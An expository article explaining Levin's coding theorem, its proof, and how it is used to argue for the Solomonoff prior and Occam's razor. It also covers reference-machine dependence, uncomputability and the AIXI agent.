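# Levin's coding theorem as a justification for the Solomonoff prior and Occam's razor

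## What the coding theorem says and how it is proved

Levin's coding theorem is a result in algorithmic information theory, which measures objects by the computer programs that produce them. The theorem relates the length of the shortest program that makes a universal computer print a given string of bits to the probability that the same computer prints the string when its program is chosen by coin flips. A string with a short program must have a fairly high probability. Leonid Levin showed in 1974 that the converse also holds, meaning that any string that random programs print with high probability has a short program. The length of the shortest program determines the probability up to a constant factor.

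Ray Solomonoff, Marcus Hutter and others use this theorem and related results to argue that an ideal reasoner should give simpler hypotheses more weight, which is one reading of Occam's razor. How much the argument establishes depends on the theorem's exact statement, particularly on a constant whose size the theorem does not specify.

### The reference machine and its programs

The theorem assumes a fixed computer U, called the reference machine. U is a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and its programs are finite strings of 0s and 1s. U reads a program p from left to right, one bit at a time. The notation U(p) = x means that U halts on p and outputs the string x.

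The programs must be self-delimiting, which means that no halting program is the beginning of another. The set {0, 10, 110, 111} meets this condition, but {0, 01, 10} does not, because 0 is the beginning of 01 and a machine that has read a 0 cannot determine whether the program has ended. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) explains why adding a stop symbol to the end of each program does not remove the need for this condition. If the machine rejects every input that continues past the stop symbol, the programs are already self-delimiting. If it accepts padded inputs as further valid programs, the probabilities of the programs can add up to more than one.

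U must also be universal, meaning that for every self-delimiting machine T there is a fixed string t such that U, given t followed by p, produces whatever T produces from p. Simulating T therefore takes |t| extra bits, where |t| is the length of t, and the proof of the theorem relies on this number being the same for every program p.

Self-delimiting programs obey the Kraft inequality: if no string in a set is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all strings p in the set is at most 1. To prove this, let each string p stand for the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion starts with p, so that 0 stands for the left half and 10 for the quarter from 1/2 to 3/4. The interval for p has length 2^(−|p|), and two intervals overlap only if one string is the beginning of the other. The intervals for a self-delimiting set therefore do not overlap, so their total length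 is at most 1. The same intervals can be used to prove the converse: for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, there are codewords of those lengths, none of which is the beginning of another.

### Complexity and algorithmic probability

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that makes U print x and halt. A million zeros have low complexity, and so do the first million binary digits of π, because short programs can generate them. An n-bit string never needs much more than n bits. Gács (2021), *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, gives the bound n + 2 log2 n + c for some constant c, where the program contains the string itself plus about 2 log2 n bits that mark where the string ends. A counting argument summarised in Hu (2025), *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, shows that fewer than one in a thousand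 n-bit strings has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

Now let a fair coin supply the bits that U reads. The chance that the flips begin with a particular program p is 2^(−|p|). The algorithmic probability of x adds up these chances over every program that prints x:

m(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p with U(p) = x.

By the Kraft inequality, the values of m(x) over all strings sum to at most 1. The sum is less than 1 because some sequences of flips make U run forever, and such an incomplete assignment of probabilities is called a semimeasure. The programs must be self-delimiting, because on an ordinary universal Turing machine the corresponding sum over halting programs diverges (Vitányi, 2012, *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability*) and so could not serve as a probability.

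No program computes m(x) exactly, but a program can approach it from below. It interleaves all the programs of U, running one step of program 1, then another step of program 1 and a first step of program 2, and so on, so that every program that halts eventually finishes. Whenever a program p halts with output x, the procedure adds 2^(−|p|) to a running total for x. The total never falls, and it converges to m(x). No one can tell at any stage how much is still missing, since a program that has run for a billion steps may halt at the next one. A quantity that a program can approximate from below in this way is called lower semicomputable. K(x) can instead be approximated from above, because the same search finds shorter and shorter programs for x, but it doesn't establish that the latest is the shortest.

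### The statement and its easy half

The coding theorem asserts that there is a constant c, which depends on U but not on x, such that for every string x

−log2 m(x) ≤ K(x) ≤ −log2 m(x) + c.

Mathematicians usually shorten this to K(x) = −log2 m(x) + O(1), where O(1) is an error that stays within a fixed bound. In terms of probabilities, m(x) lies between 2^(−K(x)) and 2^c · 2^(−K(x)).

The left-hand inequality follows from the definition of m(x) as a sum over programs for x. The shortest such program has K(x) bits and contributes 2^(−K(x)) to the sum, so m(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)).

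The right-hand inequality is much less obvious. Infinitely many programs may print x, and the definitions alone don't prevent a string from getting its probability from very many long programs while having no short one. If the theorem is true, any shortest program for x on a universal machine contributes at least a fraction 2^(−c) of the total, where c is the same for every x. A string of any length therefore has at most 2^c shortest programs.

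### Where many long programs do not yield a short one

On a restricted machine, a string's programs can together be far more probable than its shortest program alone. Suppose a machine V prints a string s whenever its input begins with 00000, but first reads and ignores sixteen more bits. Then s has 2^16 programs of 21 bits each and none shorter. Each program has probability 2^(−21), about one in two million, so together they have probability 2^16 × 2^(−21) = 2^(−5), or one in 32. An estimate based on a single shortest program would be too small by a factor of 65,536.

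A universal machine can recover the wasted bits because only a few strings can have high probability. Probabilities add up to at most 1, so at most 32 strings can have a probability of 1/32 or more. A fixed program can generate the list of these strings, and five bits are enough to pick one from it. A string with 2^16 programs of 21 bits on U has a probability of at least 2^16 × 2^−21 = 1/32, so it must also have a program of about 5 bits plus a constant. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (Banerjee, 2026) gives the general rule that k programs of length n for the same string imply a program of length n − log2 k + O(1).

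With numbers this small, the constant might well exceed the sixteen bits in question, so a second machine is a better example. Let W read a program p for U, then read and ignore as many further bits as p contains, and then print U(p). Each n-bit program for U becomes 2^n programs of 2n bits for W, and their total probability is 2^(−n), the same as the original program's. W therefore prints every string with the same probability as U, but its shortest programs are twice as long. The gap between the two sides of the theorem grows without limit as strings become more complex. W can print everything that U can, but it isn't universal, because simulating U on it doubles the length of every program and the definition of universality allows only a fixed number of extra bits.

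### The hard half, step by step

The proof gives every string x a codeword of roughly −log2 m(x) bits and builds one decoder that turns codewords back into strings. U can then simulate the decoder. If m were computable, a standard construction from information theory would work. It cuts the line from 0 to 1 into pieces of length m(x), one for each string x, and names each string by an interval inside its piece. Ruffini's sketch of the proof goes directly from the existence of such a code to a fixed decoder, and so skips the main difficulty, which is that no decoder can compute m. Vitányi gives a complete proof of a more general version in which the machine also receives side information, and *The coding theorem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an elementary proof. Both proofs assign codewords while the approximation to m is still growing.

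We start the interleaved run of all programs and keep a running total for each string. Each time the total for a string x first exceeds a threshold 2^(−k) (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), we cut a piece of length 2^(−(k+1)) from the left end of what remains of the line and assign it to x. If the total passes several thresholds at once, we count only the highest. Every piece of that length contains the interval of some string of k + 2 bits, wherever the piece begins, and that string becomes a codeword for x.

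Suppose, for instance, that x is the only string and that its total rises to 3/32, then to 5/32, then to 9/32, where it stays. When the total passes 1/16, x receives the piece from 0 to 1/32 and the codeword 000000. When the total passes 1/8, x receives the piece from 1/32 to 3/32 and the codeword 00001. When it passes 1/4, x receives the piece from 3/32 to 7/32 and the codeword 0010. None of the three codewords is the beginning of another. The two longer ones turn out to be unnecessary, but the procedure could not predict that the total would keep rising, and it cannot take back a codeword after issuing it.

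The extra codewords fit on the line because the pieces assigned to them shrink geometrically. If 2^(−k) is the highest threshold that the total for x ever passes, the pieces for x have lengths of at most 2^(−(k+1)), 2^(−(k+2)), 2^(−(k+3)) and so on. Together they take up at most 2^(−k), which is less than m(x). In the example, they take up 7/32 of the line, and the string's probability is 9/32. The pieces for all strings therefore take up less than the sum of all m(x), which is at most 1, so the line never runs out of room.

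This uses a stronger form of the classical Kraft inequality. The classical construction sorts the codeword lengths before assigning codewords, but here the lengths arrive one at a time, in an unpredictable order and without end. Calude and Grozea credit the extension to Gregory Chaitin in *Kraft-Chaitin Inequality Revisited*, while *The coding theorem* cites a textbook that attributes it to Levin.

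The shortest codeword for x has k + 2 bits, where 2^(−k) is the largest threshold that the total passes. Since the total never passes the next threshold up, 2^(−(k−1)), m(x) is at most 2^(−(k−1)), and so k is at most −log2 m(x) + 1. The codeword therefore has at most −log2 m(x) + 3 bits. In the example, −log2(9/32) is about 1.8, and the shortest codeword has four bits.

It remains to decode. Let D be the machine that repeats the whole procedure from the start, compares each codeword it issues with the bits on its input, and prints the corresponding string when it finds a match. D needs no table of m. It only has to rerun a computation that unfolds in the same way every time. Its valid inputs are the codewords, none of which is the beginning of another, so D is a self-delimiting machine. Because U is universal, some fixed string d makes U behave like D. The string d followed by the best codeword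 for x is then a program for x on U, and

K(x) ≤ −log2 m(x) + 3 + |d|.

The constant c in the theorem is thus at most three bits plus the length of a program for the decoder, neither of which depends on x.

The argument used only two facts about m. Its values add up to at most 1, and a program can approximate it from below. The same argument therefore shows that K(x) ≤ −log2 P(x) + c_P for any other assignment P of probabilities with these two properties. Vitányi derives this as a corollary, where c_P is the complexity of P up to a further constant.

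### From a logarithmic gap to a constant one

According to Gács's account of the history, Solomonoff's 1964 articles on inductive inference introduced both complexity and a priori probability, and Kolmogorov arrived at complexity independently while looking for a measure of information and randomness. A 1970 survey by Alexander Zvonkin and Levin then introduced a universal semicomputable measure, as V'yugin (2019), a mathematician who worked with Levin, recalls in his memoir *Kolmogorov complexity in the USSR (1975–1982)*.

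Levin's dissertation of January 1971, translated into English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (Levin, 2010), came close to the coding theorem. It proves that the negative logarithm of a string x's probability under the largest semicomputable distribution exceeds the string's complexity K(x) by at most about 2 log2 K(x). For a string of complexity 1,000, this leaves an uncertainty of about 20 bits, or a factor of about a million in probability, and the uncertainty grows with complexity. The logarithmic term arises because the dissertation used the older definition of complexity, in which programs did not have to mark their own end. V'yugin reports that the examiners in Novosibirsk failed the dissertation despite favourable reports from every reviewer and from Kolmogorov.

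Self-delimiting programs removed the logarithm. Vitányi credits the finished theorem to Levin's 1974 paper *Laws of Information Conservation (Nongrowth) and Aspects of the Foundation of Probability*, whose abstract instead describes a new definition of the quantity of information and a proof that random processes cannot increase it. Péter Gács published related proofs the same year. Chaitin published independent work in 1975 and, as *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* notes, credited N. Pippenger.

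Levin also conjectured an equally tight link between probability and program length for monotone machines, which print a sequence bit by bit and need never halt. Gács refuted this by showing that the gap can exceed any constant for these machines. The exact coding theorem therefore applies to finite strings and halting programs, and it does not carry over unchanged to the Solomonoff prior for sequences, which uses monotone machines.

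### What a constant factor is worth

Suppose two strings a and b have K(a) = 20 and K(b) = 50. If the theorem held exactly, a would be 2^30 (about a billion) times as probable as b. With the error, m(a) is between 2^(−20) and 2^(c−20), and m(b) is between 2^(−50) and 2^(c−50), so the ratio m(a)/m(b) is between 2^(30−c) and 2^(30+c). Ruffini proves the same relation in logarithmic form, where the logarithm of the ratio equals the difference in complexity, up to O(1).

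What the theorem implies about a and b depends on c. If c is 10, a is between about a million and a trillion times as probable as b. If c is 30, the theorem guarantees only that a is at least as probable as b. If c is 40, it does not determine which is more probable. The proof bounds c by the length of a program that simulates every program of U and keeps track of codewords. That program would probably take hundreds of bits in an everyday programming language, although the true gap for a particular pair of strings may be far smaller than the bound. The theorem still ranks strings whose complexities differ by many thousands of bits, but not strings whose complexities differ by less than c.

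## The argument from the theorem to a preference for simple hypotheses

The coding theorem is about strings and programs, not evidence or belief. To argue from it to Occam's razor, one has to decide what counts as a hypothesis and how probable each one is before any evidence. The usual argument, which goes back to Solomonoff's 1964 articles, has four steps.

1. Treat hypotheses as programs. Encode the observations as a string of bits x. A hypothesis that explains x is then a program that makes the reference machine U print x.
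2. Keep every hypothesis that fits the observations. This rule, the principle of multiple explanations, comes from the Greek philosopher Epicurus. Here it means that no program for x starts with a probability of zero.
3. Choose among streams of input bits without favour. By this principle of indifference, each bit that U reads is as likely to be 0 as 1, so a program of n bits has probability 2^(−n).
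4. Apply the coding theorem. The programs for x together have probability m(x), which equals 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor. Outputs with short programs are therefore exponentially more probable than outputs with only long ones, which is a form of Occam's razor.

A preference for short programs already follows from indifference, since a 10-bit program has probability 2^(−10) and a 20-bit program only 2^(−20). The theorem then shows that a string with no short program cannot have a high probability just because many long programs produce it.

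The argument depends on applying indifference to programs rather than outputs. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitányi, 2007) uses the example of a string of one hundred 1s. Fair coin flips produce this string with probability 2^(−100), the same as any other 100-bit string, yet most people would suspect a simple rule. Suppose U has a 20-bit program for it. If the coin flips supply the program instead of the output, the string's probability is at least 2^(−20), which is 2^80 times as high. Indifference over outputs would also rule out learning, because after ninety-nine 1s the next bit would still be equally likely to be 0 or 1.

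### What the proponents claim

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, derive the probabilities of programs by counting. They suppose that the world runs on some program of at most L bits, and they give each of the 2^L strings of length L the same probability. A shorter program counts once for every way of padding it to L bits, since U ignores the padding. If L is 10, a 3-bit program has 2^7 = 128 padded versions among the 1,024 strings, and a 6-bit program has 16. Their probabilities are therefore 1/8 and 1/64, even though all ten-bit strings are equally likely. Any larger L gives the same fractions. The derivation needs the limit L because infinitely many programs cannot have equal probabilities that add up to one.

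From this, Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that indifference and logical deduction alone lead to a predictor that favours simple descriptions, and they call the result "a fundamental justification for Occam's razor". Elsewhere in the treatise, however, they treat the razor as a premise when they introduce the weights 2^(−K(v)) for hypotheses v as a prior designed to satisfy both Epicurus and Occam. Every weight is positive, simpler hypotheses get larger weights, and by the Kraft inequality the weights sum to at most 1. Hutter and colleagues also list Occam's razor among the two philosophical principles on which algorithmic probability rests, and say only that m formalises it. Formalising the razor achieves much less than deriving it, and a derivation is only as strong as the case for indifference over bit streams in particular.

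Solomonoff proposed several models of prediction in 1964. Sterkenburg (2026) writes in *Solomonoff Induction* that the presentation was not fully rigorous and that Levin supplied the formal framework a few years later. Solomonoff later described algorithmic probability as a kind of gold standard for induction systems. Hutter (2010) claims in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* that science is the application of Occam's razor and that Solomonoff's theory essentially solves the problem of induction. He concedes, though, that the arguments need more elaboration to convince other scientists.

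### Three ways of assigning probability

The four steps use m, which assigns probabilities to complete outputs. A forecaster usually has the beginning of a sequence and wants to know how it continues. The Solomonoff prior M is the version for this purpose:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

The programs run on a monotone machine and need not halt. A program is minimal if removing its last bit would stop it from producing all of x, so the sum does not count padded copies separately. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

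*Kolmogorov Complexity and Algorithmic Randomness* (Shen, Uspensky and Vereshchagin, 2017) warns against confusing the two kinds of semimeasure. A string of n 1s illustrates why. Suppose a 15-bit program prints 1s forever. It contributes to M for every n, so M never falls below 2^(−15). But m must shrink towards zero, because its values over all n add up to at most 1. A program that prints exactly n 1s and then halts has to specify n, which takes about 20 bits or more for most numbers near a million. If a forecaster used m in place of M, the odds of another 1 would depend on whether n + 1 was a simpler number than n.

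The universal mixture assigns weights to hypotheses:

ξ(x) = the sum of 2^(−K(v)) · v(x) over all lower semicomputable semimeasures v.

Each v is a hypothesis that may involve chance, such as "every bit is 1 with probability 2/3", and v(x) is the probability under v that a sequence begins with x. K(v) is the complexity of v's number in a fixed computable list of such hypotheses.

M and ξ have different definitions, but they agree up to a constant factor. M is one of the semimeasures in the list, so ξ(x) is at least a fixed fraction of M(x). ξ is also lower semicomputable, and M dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, so M(x) is at least a fixed fraction of ξ(x). Rathmanner and Hutter's informal explanation is that any hypothesis involving chance is a mixture of deterministic ones.

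The agreement does not determine how probable any single hypothesis is. The discussion below Leon Lang's essay *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* includes a small example. Let v be an even mixture of two hypotheses, v0 and v1. Giving all three a weight of 1/3 leads to the same predictions as giving v0 and v1 a weight of 1/2 each and leaving v out. So accepting M as a predictor does not commit someone to the weights 2^(−K(v)).

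### Where the argument uses the coding theorem

Lang constructs a mixture that does not need the theorem. The opening bits of a random stream describe a hypothesis v, and the remaining bits serve as the random input on which v runs. M(x) then equals the average of v(x) over all hypotheses, weighted by the probability that the opening bits describe v. This weight is the sum of the probabilities of all descriptions of v, long and short.

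The coding theorem lets us replace such a sum with its largest term. The probability that a random program prints i, the number of a hypothesis in the list, and then halts is m(i). Because i is a finite string, m(i) equals 2^(−K(i)) up to a constant factor. A hypothesis therefore gets roughly the same weight whether we sample descriptions of its number at random or use only the length of the shortest one.

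This holds for numbers in a list, each of which stands for one formulation of a hypothesis. The same hypothesis can appear under many numbers, just as two differently written programs can sort data in the same way. To add up all descriptions of a hypothesis across its numbers, the decoder in the theorem's proof would have to detect when two programs define the same probabilities for every string, which no algorithm can do in general. Nobody has shown that the theorem holds for hypotheses identified by what they predict, and Lang concludes that it probably fails for them. If so, a hypothesis could be likely to come up in random sampling because it has an enormous number of long descriptions, even though it has no short one.

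### The gap for sequences

For a sequence that may continue, the natural measure of simplicity is Km(x), the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. As with finite strings, a short program guarantees a high probability, but a sequence with a high probability may not have an equally short program. *On the relation between descriptional complexity and algorithmic probability* (Gács, 1983) refuted Levin's conjecture by showing that Km(x) can exceed −log2 M(x) by more than any constant.

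The proof for finite strings assigns each string a piece of the line from 0 to 1, and the position of one string's piece doesn't restrict where another's must lie. With sequences, the space for 0 must contain the spaces for 00 and 01, and so on at every level. Shen, Uspensky and Vereshchagin compare this to organisations whose divisions and subdivisions keep asking for more room, where the manager can never take back space already allotted. A string may end up with plenty of space in total but only in scattered fragments, while a short program needs one unbroken piece. Gács turned the problem into a game in which a User sends growing requests for memory and a Server fills them from write-once memory. For each item, the Server must provide some of the space in one piece, which gives the item a short address.

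The gap between Km(x) and −log2 M(x) grows slowly. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, quotes an upper bound of 2 log2 Km(x) plus a constant from the 1970 survey by Zvonkin and Levin. For a string whose shortest program has 500 bits, that is about 18 bits plus the constant. Levin also proved that the gap stays bounded along almost every sequence from a computable source, though the bound depends on the sequence. Sequences with short programs therefore still have high probability, and those with only long programs have low probability, but Rathmanner and Hutter's statement that M(x) is approximately 2^(−K(x)) is too strong. K(x) counts only programs that halt, and Gács shows in his lecture notes that it can exceed −log2 M(x) by as much as the complexity of the length of x, up to a constant. The string of n 1s comes close to this maximum.

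Even a small gap can matter for prediction, because prediction depends on ratios of probabilities. Hutter describes a universal machine on which one 10-bit program prints zeros forever and 1,022 others each print a different number of zeros, from none to 1,021, followed by a 1. The one remaining 10-bit string gives access to an ordinary universal machine. Suppose the true sequence is all zeros and 500 have appeared. The shortest program that continues with a 0 and the shortest that continues with a 1 both have 10 bits, so a forecaster who compares only the shortest programs has no reason to expect another 0. This tie lasts for 1,022 steps. M includes all the programs. After 500 zeros, 523 of the 10-bit programs still fit and only one of them prints a 1 next, so M gives a 1 a probability of about 1/523. Hutter also proves that in environments involving chance, predictions from the shortest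 program can fail to approach the true probabilities. Much of M's success as a predictor thus comes from keeping every hypothesis that fits, as Epicurus recommended, rather than from choosing the simplest.

### Why the prior predicts well

Solomonoff's convergence theorem, published in 1978, implies that someone who uses M will predict correctly. Nothing so far implies this, and the proof of the convergence theorem does not use the coding theorem.

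Log loss is one way to score a forecaster. If the forecaster gave probability q to the bit that occurs, the loss is −log2 q bits. The loss is one bit when q is 1/2, two bits when q is 1/4, and zero when q is 1. Because the probabilities of successive bits multiply, the losses over a string x add up to −log2 of the probability that the forecaster gave to x.

Now let the data come from a computable source s, which may be deterministic or involve chance. A forecaster who knew s would lose −log2 s(x) bits in total. One who uses the mixture ξ loses −log2 ξ(x). Since ξ(x) is a sum that includes the term 2^(−K(s)) · s(x), it is at least as large as that term, and so

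−log2 ξ(x) ≤ −log2 s(x) + K(s).

The forecaster who starts without knowing the source therefore loses at most K(s) bits more than the one who knows it. Sterkenburg proves this for mixtures in general, and the bound holds on every string, not only on average. For M the bound is K(s) plus a constant, because M and ξ agree up to a constant factor.

If a source has K(s) = 100, the forecaster's total excess loss is at most 100 bits, whether it predicts a thousand bits or a trillion. Over a million predictions, the average excess is at most 0.0001 bits each. If the source is deterministic, its own loss is zero, so the forecaster's entire loss is at most 100 bits. Each wrong guess means the forecaster gave the right bit a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit to the loss, so it makes at most 100 wrong guesses. Each wrong guess also at least halves the total weight of the remaining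 hypotheses. The true source keeps its initial weight of 2^(−100), so the total can halve at most 100 times.

If a source involves chance, the forecaster's probabilities should come to match the source's. In Hutter and colleagues' statement of Solomonoff's theorem, the expected sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities is at most K(s) · (ln 2)/2, or about 35 when K(s) = 100. Each difference of more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to this sum, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 3,500. The bound does not limit when they occur.

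The proof requires only that the true source have some positive weight. If that weight is w, the excess loss is at most −log2 w bits, so a prior that gave the 100-bit source a weight of 2^(−30) would have a bound of 30 bits. Sterkenburg therefore attributes the method's success to dominance, not simplicity. The general form of the coding theorem implies that no rival weighting that a program can approximate from below exceeds 2^(−K(i)) by more than a constant factor. Such a weighting can therefore improve the bound by at most a constant number of bits, however complex the source. The guarantee is also weak for complex sources, since it allows a billion wrong guesses if K(s) is a billion.

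### From prediction to action: AIXI

In 2000, Hutter extended Solomonoff's method from prediction to decisions with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that acts in an unknown environment. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. A hypothesis about the environment is a program q that reads the agent's actions and prints the observations and rewards that follow.

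To choose an action, AIXI discards every program that conflicts with its history so far and gives each remaining program the weight 2^(−|q|), as in the Solomonoff prior. It then considers every possible plan, where a plan can make later actions depend on later observations. The value of a plan is

the sum of 2^(−|q|) · (the total reward that q would return under the plan),

taken over the remaining programs and up to some fixed future time. AIXI takes the first action of the plan with the highest value, and repeats the calculation once it has seen the result.

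AIXI gives simpler hypotheses more weight, but a large enough reward can lead it to act on a more complex one. Suppose two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 13, and AIXI must press one of two buttons. The shorter program has 8 times the weight of the longer, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. The shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for the left button and 0 for the right. The longer program predicts 0 for the left and 5 for the right. The expected reward is 8/9 for the left button and 5/9 for the right, so AIXI presses the left. If the longer program predicted 10 instead of 5, the right button's expected reward would be 10/9 and AIXI would press it.

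The guarantees for AIXI are weaker than those for prediction. A forecaster sees the next bit whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the consequences of the action it took, so it may never find out which program was correct if it never tries the right action. Hutter cites proofs that AIXI is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. He adds that the results "are not yet strong enough to allay all doubts", and that the main difficulty is to find a demanding standard of optimality that some agent can still meet.

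## Dependence on the reference machine, and uncomputability

K(x), m(x) and M(x) all depend on the reference machine U, and no program can compute any of them. The Solomonoff prior is hard to call objective if the choice of machine is arbitrary, and it is hard to see how anyone could use a prior that no one can compute. Proponents have a reply to each objection, but the two replies conflict.

### The invariance theorem

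Suppose U and V are both universal machines, and let t be the fixed string that makes U behave like V. The shortest program for x on V has K_V(x) bits. Putting t in front of it gives a program for x on U, and so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |t|.

By the same argument with the machines exchanged, K_V(x) is at most K_U(x) plus the length of a translator in the other direction. This gives the invariance theorem: the two complexities of a string differ by at most the length of the longer translator, which is the same for every string.

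An additive difference in complexity becomes a multiplicative factor in probability. Each program p for x on V corresponds to a program for x on U that is |t| bits longer, so m_U(x) is at least 2^(−|t|) · m_V(x). If the translators are 1,000 bits long, the complexity of a string with a complexity of a million bits differs between the machines by at most 0.1 per cent, but its probability may differ by a factor of 2^1000.

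### A one-bit program for any string

Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives an example of how large the difference can be. Let s be the result of a million coin flips. On an ordinary machine U, s almost certainly has no program much shorter than a million bits, and its probability is about 2^(−1,000,000). Let B be a machine that prints s and halts if its first input bit is 0, and runs U on the rest of the input if that bit is 1. B is universal because it behaves like U after an initial 1. On B, s has a complexity of one bit and a probability of at least 1/2, while every other string needs one bit more than on U.

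The invariance theorem still holds for U and B, but its constant is about a million bits, because a program that makes U behave like B has to contain s. The coding theorem also holds on B, where s is both simple and probable. It connects simplicity with probability on each machine, but it doesn't determine which strings are simple.

How much the choice of machine matters depends on whether we choose the machines or the string first. If we fix two machines and then consider longer and longer strings, the constant stays the same, and Sterkenburg notes that the complexities per bit converge. But someone who has a finite body of data and has yet to choose a machine is starting from a fixed string, and the difference in complexity between two machines can then be as large as we like.

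The same trick changes predictions. Let G be a machine that prints ten zeros and then 1s forever if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise runs U. Suppose U gives ten opening zeros a probability of 1/100, and ten zeros have appeared. On G, the one-bit program has weight 1/2 and all other programs that fit have a total weight of 1/200, so the probability that the next bit is 1 is at least 100/101. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares such machines to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the word "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", and which hypothesis is simpler depends on which words the language treats as basic.

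### How far more data helps

A forecaster who uses G recovers quickly. If the eleventh bit is 0, the one-bit program no longer fits, and from then on G and U give identical predictions. More generally, the Solomonoff priors of any two machines dominate each other, so they assign probability zero to the same events. Neth uses a 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins to show that, once we rescale the priors into proper probabilities, their predictions converge as data accumulate, except possibly on a set of sequences that has probability zero under the priors.

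Convergence can take arbitrarily long, depending on the reference machine. A machine could just as well have a one-bit program that outputs a billion zeros and then switches to 1s, and a forecaster using it would be confident of a 1 after the billionth zero. The bound on total loss doesn't guarantee good predictions on short sequences either. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, observe that on a machine with no programs of m bits or fewer, the bound allows a wrong guess at each of the first m steps.

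### Looking for a natural machine

B and G look contrived, which suggests restricting the choice to natural machines. Rathmanner and Hutter explored this idea, but Neth judges their attempt inconclusive. Leuenberger (2025), in *General Mathematical Proof of Occam's Razor; Upgrading Theoretical Physicists' Methodology*, proposes the lambda calculus, a formal language in which every step of a computation substitutes one expression into another. John Tromp's binary version adds the small amount of machinery needed to read and write bits. Any similarly simple language has a short emulator in the lambda calculus, so choosing that language instead would change complexities only slightly.

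Critics have called the choice of a simple reference machine circular in two ways. First, picking the simplest machine requires a measure of simplicity, which itself depends on a machine. Leuenberger replies that common sense is enough, since anyone can tell that the lambda calculus is simpler than a microprocessor with billions of logic gates. Second, critics object that insisting on a simple machine assumes Occam's razor, which the argument was supposed to prove. The reply is that the machine must be simple for the measurement to be reliable, because a complicated model can have a short program in a language with large libraries of ready-made routines.

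Common sense does exclude B, because a description of B has to include a million random bits. But it can't choose between simple languages, and these may still give the same string very different probabilities. If the languages have 100-bit translators, the probabilities could differ by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. The point about reliability also assumes that a model has a true complexity and that a language with libraries measures it wrongly. K can't supply the true complexity, because K also varies with the machine, so the reply again relies on common sense.

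Müller tried to replace common sense with mathematics by averaging over all universal machines, on the idea that an unnatural machine should be hard to emulate. U needs about a million bits to emulate B, while B needs only one to emulate U. Feeding a universal machine a random bit leaves another machine, which treats further input as the original would after that bit. Repeating this step, while always staying among universal machines, gives a random walk. If this walk had a stable long-run distribution, each machine's share of the time could serve as its weight, and contrived machines such as B would have very small weights.

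The random walk over all universal machines has no stable distribution. Müller constructs an endless series of universal machines in which the next i random bits lead from the i-th machine to the following one, unless all i bits are 0. The chance that the walk follows the series forever is 1/2 · 3/4 · 7/8 · …, or about 0.29. Because this can happen, the walk's long-run share of time at every machine is zero. Restricting the walk to certain sets of machines produces a stable distribution, but that distribution depends on the set.

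Other averages of this kind should also fail because of a symmetry. If we relabel the outputs of all machines by the same computable rule, the machines emulate one another exactly as before. An average based only on emulation would therefore have to give every string the same probability, which is impossible when there are infinitely many strings. Müller concludes that any similar method will leave some dependence on the machine.

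Solomonoff eventually gave up looking for a neutral machine. In his late papers he treated the choice as a way to express prior knowledge, much as a chemist might prefer a programming language with built-in routines for molecules. This makes the dependence useful, and it fits the view of subjective Bayesians, who expect a prior to reflect a person's beliefs. But the Solomonoff prior then no longer gives people with different beliefs a common starting point. Treating all input bits alike does not make the prior neutral if the machine that reads them already favours some hypotheses.

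### An agent that never explores

A poorly chosen reference machine adds only a limited amount to a forecaster's total loss. But Leike and Hutter show that it can do permanent damage to AIXI, the agent that maximises expected reward under a Solomonoff-style prior.

For any computable rule of behaviour, such as always pressing the left button, let h be an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts as long as the agent follows the rule, but gives zero reward forever after the agent first departs from it. Consider a prior that gives h a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of e/2, where e is a small number. Some universal machine yields a prior of this kind.

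While the agent obeys the rule, h and the ordinary prior make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. If e is 0.01, the agent remains about 99 per cent sure that disobeying means zero reward forever. With rewards between 0 and 1, its expected average reward for disobeying is at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. As long as it expects an average reward above 0.01 from pressing the left button, it therefore keeps pressing it and never tests its belief about the right button, even if the right button would give a reward of 1 every time.

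There is therefore no invariance theorem for AIXI. Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy is Pareto-optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Pareto-optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that always takes the same action. Adding exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and acts for a while as if it were true. But this changes how the agent acts and doesn't settle which prior to use.

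### What a program can approximate

A program can approximate K(x) only from above and m(x) only from below, and it can never establish how close it is. No program can compute K exactly. Suppose a 1,000-bit program did. A program of perhaps 1,200 bits could then go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above 10,000. But a string printed by a 1,200-bit program cannot have a complexity above 10,000. The same argument rules out a program for m, since by the coding theorem such a program would determine K to within a constant.

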